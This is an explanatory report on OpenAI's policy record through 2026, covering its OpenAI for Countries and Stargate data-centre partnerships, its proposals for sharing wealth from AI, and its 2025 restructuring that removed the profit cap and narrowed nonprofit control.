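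Stargate is the venture through which OpenAI builds data centres. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. They aimed to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

On 7 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, which offered partnerships to other governments. OpenAI would help build data centres inside the partner country, adapt ChatGPT to its language and public services, and manage the security of the models. The partner would help pay for the infrastructure, and both would put money into a fund for local start-ups.

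Partner countries that wanted their own data centres would also help pay for US ones by investing in the expansion of Stargate itself. OpenAI described this as an investment in "continued US-led AI leadership".

OpenAI wrote that local data centres would support "the sovereignty of a country's data", which implies that the data would stay in that country. It didn't specify who would own the buildings or the chips. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI works with the American officials who control exports to decide where to deploy its technology, which gives the American government a say as well.

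OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects. Besides the three below, it has announced projects in countries including Norway, South Korea and Argentina. A data centre can take years to start operating after it is announced, and some partnerships involve no new computing capacity.

| Partner | Agreement | Planned capacity | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, May 2025 | 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 | First 200 megawatts nearly finished in October 2026, according to an executive |
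| United Kingdom | Memorandum of July 2025, followed by Stargate UK | Several sites, with the data-centre company Nscale | Still a plan when announced |
| Estonia | Localised ChatGPT for students | None | Pilot running in February 2026 |

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UK* that the plan would let its models run on British computers for uses "where jurisdiction matters".

### The United Arab Emirates

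The first partner, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. In May 2025 its president and Trump attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest of its kind outside the United States.

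A week later OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that is the first phase of the campus. The builder is G42, an Emirati technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster with G42, according to Bénin Web TV's *Émirats : le projet IA de 5 GW revu après les frappes iraniennes*.

In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives no amount. It mentions the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, but that pledge covers the whole American economy. OpenAI also wrote that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but did not explain what this would add, since residents could already use ChatGPT.

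The UAE's main attraction is electricity. At full load, 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, almost three times the 3 terawatt-hours that all the country's data centres used in 2025. State-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, so they can build faster than American developers, who may wait years for a grid connection. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes this coordination as harder for competitors to copy than cheap energy.

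War has since made the location more dangerous. Iranian strikes hit two of Amazon's Emirati data centres in March 2026, and a month later Iran's military released a video that presented Stargate as a target, The National reported. Altman's 2024 security plank had covered hacking but not missile attacks. By September the government was revising the 5-gigawatt plan, according to six Reuters sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It was considering a network of smaller sites, some underground, with air defences. Each site would need its own power and cooling, and splitting up the chips can slow the training of large models.

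Reports differ on how much is ready. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that an executive at a state-owned AI company said work "never stopped" and the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. The National reported the same month that it was unclear how far that stage had progressed and that everything beyond the first phase existed only on paper. The 200 megawatts will be 4% of the planned campus. Access to advanced American chips without individual licences runs out around April 2027.

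The relationship has grown anyway. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI and G42 announced a partnership with ADNOC, the state oil company, which plans to use OpenAI's models to manage production and expects to prepare some field plans in hours instead of months. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also described agreements on using AI in public administration. Lee reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) that Gulf funds were discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

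### What makes this AI "democratic"?

OpenAI's definition of democratic AI doesn't require a partner to hold elections, so a monarchy could qualify. At the programme's launch, OpenAI defined the term by "long-standing democratic principles" and gave three examples: people are free to choose how they use and direct AI, governments don't use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. Lehane's Tier I also depended on how a country deployed AI, not on how it chose its rulers.

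This position is coherent, because a government might let its citizens use an uncensored chatbot without letting them vote, and they would be better off for it. But the second condition is hard to verify where courts, newspapers and opposition parties can't hold the government to account. The UAE's national security adviser chairs the company building the data centre in Abu Dhabi. Lehane had also suggested barring partners' data centres from supporting military or intelligence missions for "human rights violators", but he didn't define the term. Human rights groups have long accused the UAE of jailing peaceful critics.

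In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promised not to let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance in any country. A localised ChatGPT may change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires OpenAI to remove something from an answer, ChatGPT will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

These rules are stricter than a general promise to respect local culture, but they leave two gaps. Users who learn that ChatGPT has removed political criticism still can't read it, so disclosure doesn't prevent censorship. The rules also cover only OpenAI's models, and other companies' models could run under different rules in the four-fifths of the planned Abu Dhabi campus that is outside the Stargate cluster.

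The practical argument for working with such governments is that they would otherwise buy from China. G42 had used Chinese hardware and said in 2023 that it would phase that hardware out, so American pressure can change a partner's suppliers. It is less clear that this pressure changes how a government treats its citizens. OpenAI has also not explained what it would do if a partner broke the rules after the data centre was running.

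Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the more basic criticism that there is "nothing democratic" about how OpenAI and Anthropic deployed their systems, because the companies never asked people whether they wanted them. Few companies ask the public before launching a product, but OpenAI, unlike most, claims that its products help spread democracy.

### Control or dependence?

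Partners gain local computing capacity, services in their own language and more control over where their data are stored, but OpenAI keeps control of the models. In its security principles of May 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody would get access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that some advanced models might be too risky for certain locations. It also listed keeping "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America" among the programme's three guiding principles. A partner can therefore expect a good system, but one that it could not run alone and that foreigners could withhold.

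OpenAI has good reasons not to give its model weights to every partner. Thieves would have more places to steal them from, and no government could recall a copy. But a country that moves its schools and ministries onto ChatGPT would find it costly to leave if OpenAI raised its prices or the US government withdrew an export licence.

OpenAI reduced this dependence somewhat in August 2025, when it added its open-weight models to the programme (*Open weights and AI for all*, 2025). A country can download such a model and keep running it whatever OpenAI or the American government decides. It would still need chips, and OpenAI's strongest models remain closed.

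OpenAI also depends on its rich partners, because it needs electricity and capital on a scale that few investors can supply. Abu Dhabi, for example, has invested in Stargate through MGX. A state that finances OpenAI, supplies its electricity and buys its products has more bargaining power than a small country like Estonia. The programme may therefore give the most influence to wealthy governments, whether or not they are democratic.

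### A race and a world authority

Altman's fourth proposal is hard to reconcile with the other three. An agency like the IAEA would have to inspect Chinese labs as well as American ones, yet he wanted the coalition to keep its lead over authoritarian states. China has little reason to open its labs to inspectors from countries that deny it chips.

ICANN may offer a way to reconcile the two. The American government oversaw it at first and gave up its last formal role in 2016, so a body that starts under one country can become international. But countries accepted ICANN because everyone benefits from a single system of internet addresses, and they gave up little by joining. An AI agency might ask a country to stop building something it considers vital to its security.

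Rivals can agree to inspections while they are still competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988. But the two had roughly equal arsenals, and a country that believes it is behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts limits.

The race also makes it harder for the leader to slow down. Lehane wrote in March 2025 that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". If the lead were six months, a three-month pause for safety work would use up half of it. OpenAI could rightly answer that only a country with a lead can pause without falling behind, but then each pause requires either a large lead or a rival that pauses too.

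OpenAI's language had softened by 2026. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI supported a leading American role in setting international standards and suggested that policymakers consider international governance bodies for frontier AI. The agenda didn't mention China, whereas the March 2025 submission had made beating Chinese-led AI a central aim. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since the ten countries in OpenAI's standards plan that September did not include China. But Altman reminded the UN Security Council the same month that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technology before.

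The American and Chinese governments were by then discussing incident notifications, which don't require either side to stop racing. Both gain from knowing that a cyberattack came from a runaway system and not from the other's army. A shared limit on capability would require much more, because each government would need proof that the other was obeying it.

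## How does OpenAI propose to share the wealth from AGI?

Since 2021, Altman has suggested several ways to prevent most of the profits from AI going to a small number of shareholders, and OpenAI began to publish its own proposals in 2026. Altman also argued in 2024 that an American-led coalition would spread AI's benefits widely, though a country can lead in AI while few people share the profits.

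### The American Equity Fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from workers to owners. He expected income taxes to then do even less to reduce inequality, so he wanted the government to tax companies and land instead. Every year, companies above a certain valuation would hand over 2.5% of their market value in new shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. The proceeds would go into an American Equity Fund, which would pay every citizen over 18 in dollars and shares each year. People could use the money as they liked, but could not sell future payments or borrow against them.

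Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. His figures lead there in five steps:

1. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, or $80 trillion together.
2. Both double in ten years, to $160 trillion. This requires growth of about 7.2% a year.
3. The tax makes these assets less attractive and lowers their value by 15%, to $136 trillion.
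4. A 2.5% tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
5. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each, of which about $8,500 would be in shares.

Altman wrote that company values had at least doubled per decade on average over the past century, but admitted that his assumption for land was somewhat faster than the historical rate. The payment changes considerably if the assumptions fail:

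| Assumption | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|
| Altman's case | $13,600 |
| Values rise by half instead of doubling | $10,200 |
| Values do not rise at all | $6,800 |
| Values double, but the tax lowers them by a third | $10,700 |
| Company values quadruple and land doubles | $22,100 |

The 15% estimate of the loss is probably too low. Suppose a plot of land earns $5,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 5% return, so it sells for $100,000. Once the tax applies, buyers need another 2.5% to cover it and will pay only about $66,700, a third less. The price would fall by just 15% if buyers wanted a return of about 14%, far more than most land earns. Shares would similarly lose value because each year's new shares would dilute the old ones. Altman also counted the value of all companies, although the tax would exempt small ones.

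Altman's timing also depends on AI. The full 2.5% rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50%, which he noted had taken 13 years before 2019. At that pace, nobody would receive the full payment within a decade. Altman expected AI to make growth much faster and to lower prices, so that the payment would buy more. If prices halved every two years, as he asked readers to imagine, $13,500 would buy as much after ten years as $432,000 did at the start.

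A tax paid in shares is harder to avoid than a tax on profits. A company can disguise its profits or move them abroad, but it can't easily hide its share price from the tax authority while keeping it high for investors. Altman acknowledged that companies might try to leave the country or stay private. He suggested taxing foreign companies according to their American revenue and letting large private companies build up a tax debt until they went public. He called it a larger problem that companies might pay out money to shareholders instead of investing it, and he had no answer to that.

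Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990, but only four still did in 2017, which gives some reason to doubt Altman's plan. His tax would avoid some of those countries' difficulties, since stock exchanges value listed companies every day and land can't move abroad. But the American Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax on land among the states by population, so states with cheap land would need higher rates. Altman did propose a constitutional amendment, but only to stop voters from raising the tax too far.

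### What a thousand dollars a month did

A guaranteed-income trial that Altman backed is the closest thing to a test of such payments. The University of Toronto Department of Economics reports that OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman started.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which two nonprofits in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to this group or to a control group of 2,000, who received $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their households had earned an average of about $29,900 in 2019.

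People who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The household's other income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received. The larger payment exceeded the control group's by $11,400 a year, so a typical household ended up roughly $8,200 a year better off.

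Recipients used most of the time they gained for leisure. They did not find better jobs, start noticeably more businesses or earn significantly more degrees, although the estimates for education were larger among younger people. They spent most of the money on everyday goods and services. According to OpenResearch, quoted in Futurism, stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell significantly in the first year, but "those effects fade out by the second and third years". OpenResearch added that cash alone can't solve chronic illness or a lack of childcare. University of Chicago Urban Labs pointed out that the early findings don't cover benefits for recipients' children.

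The trial is good evidence of what happens when poorer young adults receive an extra $1,000 a month in an economy with plenty of work. It undermines both the fear that most people would stop working and the hope that they would use time away from work to retrain or start companies. Altman's fund would pay a similar amount, so the results are relevant to its early years.

The trial's results are much weaker evidence about a world with AGI. Pay for low-income workers was rising quickly during the trial, whereas Altman expects the price of labour to collapse. Recipients also knew the payments would end, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. Paying every adult might raise local rents, an effect that a trial of a thousand people across 19 counties couldn't show. If wages disappeared altogether, a couple would receive about $27,000 from Altman's fund, slightly less than the trial's households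 had before it began. It would then hardly matter if people worked two hours less, and the size of the payment would matter much more.

### A slice of GPT-7

In May 2024, two months before the trial's results came out, Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that people might receive computing power instead of money. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him describing "Universal Basic Compute", in which everybody gets "a slice of GPT-7's compute" to use, resell or donate, for example to cancer research. His reason was that "you own like part of the productivity", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. TechSpot noted that he never gave further detail.

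The most important detail is how the slice is measured. Suppose it is a fixed amount of work by GPT-7. If the price of such work falls tenfold a year, as Altman says it does, a slice worth $1,000 would sell for $100 a year later and $10 the year after that. The owner could still get the same work from it but couldn't rely on selling it for income. A fixed percentage of all computing capacity would hold its value better, because it would amount to more computing as companies built more data centres.

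Cash is more useful than compute to anyone who needs food or housing, because they would first have to find a buyer for the compute. If millions of people want to sell at once, the likely buyers are a few large companies that can set a low price. Unlike cash, compute would also make its owner dependent on OpenAI, which could change the model, restrict its uses or let it fall behind competitors' models.

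Owning compute offers some protection if AI becomes scarce and expensive, because owners can still use AI while a fixed cash payment buys less and less of it. Compute might also keep its value better than shares in AI companies if competition wiped out the companies' profits but left AI valuable to its users.

OpenAI would have little to share for now. At the end of 2025, its annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion. If it gave away everything its customers paid for, each American adult would receive about $80 worth a year, or each person on Earth about $2.50 worth. Universal basic compute could replace an income only if AI became a very large part of the economy.

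### Free access and the Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI already lets anyone in a supported country use a basic version of ChatGPT for free. Its June 2026 policy agenda presents this as a way to let everyone take part in the opportunities AI creates. In March 2026, Altman said he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He cited advertising as an example of a choice that might not be the most profitable.

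The personal AGI that Altman and Pachocki want for everyone on Earth would extend this approach. Free access can greatly help someone who needs a tutor or legal advice. But it gives users no claim on the profits, and an accountant who loses her job to AI gains little advantage from a tool that every other job-seeker has. Altman and Pachocki promised to work towards "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in AI's prosperity, which is weaker than promising the share itself.

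In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper it described as "intentionally early and exploratory". Its main proposal for sharing wealth was a Public Wealth Fund. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would help provide the starting capital, and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to American citizens. These would include citizens who have no money in financial markets, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Noema supported the idea because it expects wealth to go increasingly to those who "own the robots".

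In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested leading AI companies each contribute 5% of their equity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the range at 1% to 5% and reported that OpenAI had discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year. The companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them.

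Even at 5%, the fund would be small compared with Altman's 2021 plan. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke valued 5% of six large companies at about $800 billion. They calculated that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the rest gained 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. That is $560 a year for each of 250 million adults, and the fund would be empty after those ten years. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which keeps its capital and spends the returns. If a permanent fund of $800 billion paid out 4% a year, each adult would receive $128. Paying each adult $13,600 a year at that rate would require about $85 trillion.

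The reply is that a fund can start small and grow with the industry, and Americans would own part of AI before most of the gains arrive. This is reasonable if AI companies still have most of their growth ahead. But if share prices already reflect that growth, citizens would receive an expensive asset that might lose value.

Public ownership could also weaken regulation. A government that owns part of OpenAI gains when the company grows quickly, so it might hesitate to order a pause that would lower the share price. Altman saw shared ownership as a benefit because it would make everyone want the country's companies to succeed, though he conceded that the government would have to balance this against other aims. A small stake without board seats limits the conflict of interest, but a fund large enough to replace people's wages would make it much worse.

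Politicians have shown interest in public stakes in AI companies but have not settled anything. In June 2026, President Trump planned to discuss the idea with AI companies and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% stake, but no legal mechanism existed, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). When asked that autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

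In November, Lehane proposed further measures modelled on Roosevelt's New Deal, including tax incentives for people who learn to use AI and new forms of employee ownership and profit sharing. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the plan would not oblige companies to share the wealth from automation or pay for the jobs they eliminate, according to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*. Salvaggio (2026) had noted in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the April paper appeared while the company was under pressure from a planned stock market listing. A proposal that serves a company's image can still be good policy, but Brennan's objection is harder to answer because OpenAI could start sharing profits without waiting for Congress.

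### What the Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of the company, is the only one of these routes with a large fortune already. Its stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about $21 for each person on Earth.

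Its grants have been much smaller. The Foundation gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, and about $41 million in 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that nearly all of the 2025 money went to 208 American nonprofits for work such as AI literacy and training for young people. The 2025 grants equalled about 0.025% of the Foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% a year, which would have been over $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand and acquired its present stake late that October, and unlisted shares are hard to turn into grants quickly.

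The Foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly towards that pledge. At $1 billion a year, the full pledge would take 25 years. In eight months of 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织* (2026), an AI-generated article based on public information. If those figures are right, the Foundation has met its target in approved grants but only partly in money paid, and it has until March 2027 to pay the rest. In May, it committed $250 million to studying AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).

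Medical research could benefit far more people than a small dividend would. A successful Alzheimer's treatment would be worth much more than $21 to most affected families. But the Foundation's board chooses who benefits from its grants, whereas people could decide for themselves how to use a dividend. Anthropic's rival plan, which would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, has the same limitation. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that the companies had not yet decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

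### People outside the United States

OpenAI's mission concerns all of humanity, but the American Equity Fund and the Public Wealth Fund would pay only American citizens. A clerk in Nairobi could lose her job to an American model and receive nothing from either fund. Kenya's government could set up its own fund, but it has no frontier lab to tax. It could instead tax foreign AI companies on what they earn in Kenya, as Altman suggested America do with companies that moved abroad. A small country would have less power to enforce such a tax, since a company might withdraw its service.

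Universal basic compute, free access and the OpenAI Foundation's grants could reach people abroad, but access won't be equal. The Gates Foundation estimated in September 2026 that one billion people were benefiting from improving AI while seven billion were largely left behind. Speech recognition fails less than 6% of the time in English and more than ten times as often in Yoruba, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation announced projects that September on voice technology and forecasts for smallholder farmers. These could narrow the gap, but they would not give people in poorer countries a share of AI profits.

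### Which proposals belong to OpenAI?

| Proposal | Who stands behind it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund | Altman, who called it a "conversation starter" | Not OpenAI policy |
| Guaranteed income | Altman backed the trial and OpenAI helped pay for it | Research, with no company plan for regular payments |
| Universal basic compute | Altman, on a podcast | No plan |
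| Free ChatGPT | OpenAI | In operation |
| Personal AGI for everyone | OpenAI, as a company goal | No date |
| Public Wealth Fund | OpenAI, as an exploratory idea | No fund exists |
| A 5% stake for the public | Altman and OpenAI, according to press reports | Under discussion |
| Grants for health and resilience | OpenAI Foundation | Under way |

OpenAI's June 2026 agenda contains its firmest language about the Public Wealth Fund. It says the company is "committed to working with policymakers" on a plan that "contemplates" such funds, along with tax reform and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. This commits OpenAI only to taking part in a discussion. Altman likewise wrote in April that governments "may need to consider new economic models", which leaves the decision and most of the cost to governments.

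## What became of nonprofit control and the cap on profits?

OpenAI once had a way to share its profits that required no help from governments. Its structure limited what investors could earn and assigned the rest to a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI made four claims for this structure:

- The limit on returns removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.
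- The nonprofit could override any for-profit interest.
- It could cancel OpenAI's equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it.
- It could sponsor the world's most comprehensive experiment with universal basic income.

Within three years, OpenAI had abolished the limit and narrowed the nonprofit's authority.

### How the capped profit worked

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to an agreed limit, and the nonprofit owned everything beyond it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in.

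TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap once it returned $1 billion. If the investment earned $3 billion in all, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. If it earned $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

A cap can make caution more attractive. Suppose a careful release is certain to earn this investor $1 billion, while a rushed one has an even chance of earning $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, rushing is worth $1.5 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers to rush. With the cap, rushing is worth $500 million on average, and the careful release is the better choice.

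But the cap has this effect only when returns might exceed it. If the careful release would earn $200 million and the rushed one had an even chance of earning $600 million or nothing, rushing would earn $300 million on average, with or without the cap. OpenAI's first investors had much the same incentives as investors in any start-up until the company had a realistic chance of returning their money a hundredfold.

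OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors and negotiated each one separately. *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a forum post, notes that in 2021 Altman described the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investments. It also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would reach 620-fold after ten years.

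The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in it. Those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if this cost them their entire stake. These terms supported OpenAI's later claims about overriding commercial interests. But OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might update the arrangement as the world changed, so it never promised to keep this exact structure.

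### The board removes Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he would also leave the board and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over temporarily. The board said it dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Brockman quit the same day.

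The directors didn't need the investors' permission to fire Altman. But most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire him, and he was back within days. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then rebuilt the board with Taylor as chair.

The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't make the staff stay without him. A nonprofit that halted a profitable product might face the same threat, since employees with valuable shares could leave for a company willing to release it. Altman's removal is imperfect evidence for this, however, because the board's public statement accused him of a lack of candour and did not identify a dangerous system. The directors might have kept more support if they had been able to identify one.

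### The conversion plan and its reversal

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2024). The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of other affected people and a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would run charitable programmes in health care, education and science.

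OpenAI mainly argued that it needed capital. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. Investors putting in that much money wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI also objected that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. Yet in 2023 it had presented the nonprofit's freedom to override those interests as a safeguard.

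Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, saw "red flags" in the plan. He worried that a richly funded nonprofit would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Such a nonprofit could do excellent medical work without having any say over the release of AI models.

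The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to press this objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, began her review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with California's Rob Bonta. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with both offices and with civic leaders.

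OpenAI still planned to remove the cap. Altman wrote that it had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition makes it less likely that one company's investors will collect a huge share of the world's wealth. But if competition kept returns below the cap, the cap would cost investors nothing, and they would have little reason to want it removed. In 2023, the main reason OpenAI had given for the cap was the temptation to take risks. Competition doesn't weaken that temptation and may strengthen it, as OpenAI had warned in its Charter.

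### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at closing. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of these shareholders now own ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

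The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" but did not disclose the amount.

Before the change, the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the company and had a right to all profits above the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the total of those caps, so outsiders can't calculate what the nonprofit gave up. The table below assumes that the caps for investors and employees totaled $500 billion, and ignores the nonprofit's 2% stake.

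| Total value to share | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any shares from the warrant |

On these assumptions, the Foundation does better under the new structure if OpenAI is worth less than about $676 billion and worse if it is worth more. A different total for the caps would change that figure, but the Foundation would still have gained a secure share of moderate success and given up most of the extreme gains that AGI might bring, which the cap was meant to capture for the public.

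OpenAI's best reply is that money is useful before AGI arrives. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources", whereas under the caps it might have waited decades for its first large payment. OpenAI also told California that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz compared the deal to a mugging in which the victim talks the mugger down to half the money. He believed the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits. That may be true, but he couldn't establish it without knowing the caps. OpenAI could do much to settle the question by publishing the caps and the warrant's terms.

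The Foundation's wealth could also affect its judgment about safety. Not For Private Gain, whose statement on the restructuring was signed by a former OpenAI employee among others, warned that the warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution. The 26% stake creates a similar incentive, since delaying a release can lower the value of the Foundation's shares.

### The powers the Foundation kept

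The attorneys general obtained substantial protections in return for not opposing the deal. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritise safety. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

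The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the committee also has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe all meetings of the company's board. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent before selling a material part of its assets or changing its stated mission.

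These powers are much stronger than those in the December 2024 plan but weaker than the ones they replaced. The duty to put the mission first now covers only safety and security, whereas under the 2019 agreements the Charter came first in everything the company did. Not For Private Gain regretted, for example, that the new duty doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. The full extent of the committee's authority is also unclear, because when the deal closed, OpenAI had not published the September 2024 board document that defines it.

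Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the people supervising the company were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance". The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. They also require annual training for anyone on both boards, but the company's compliance chief helps to provide it.

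Ordinary shareholders also gained some power over the company's board. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% isn't enough to block a removal alone, but holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but directors might still hesitate to put the mission ahead of the interests of investors who can dismiss them.

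The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a partial counterexample, but its quick reversal supports Weissman's broader point. Not For Private Gain considered the final deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

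### Who decides when AGI has arrived?

The nonprofit also lost the right to withhold AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. Because Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to commercialise AGI at all.

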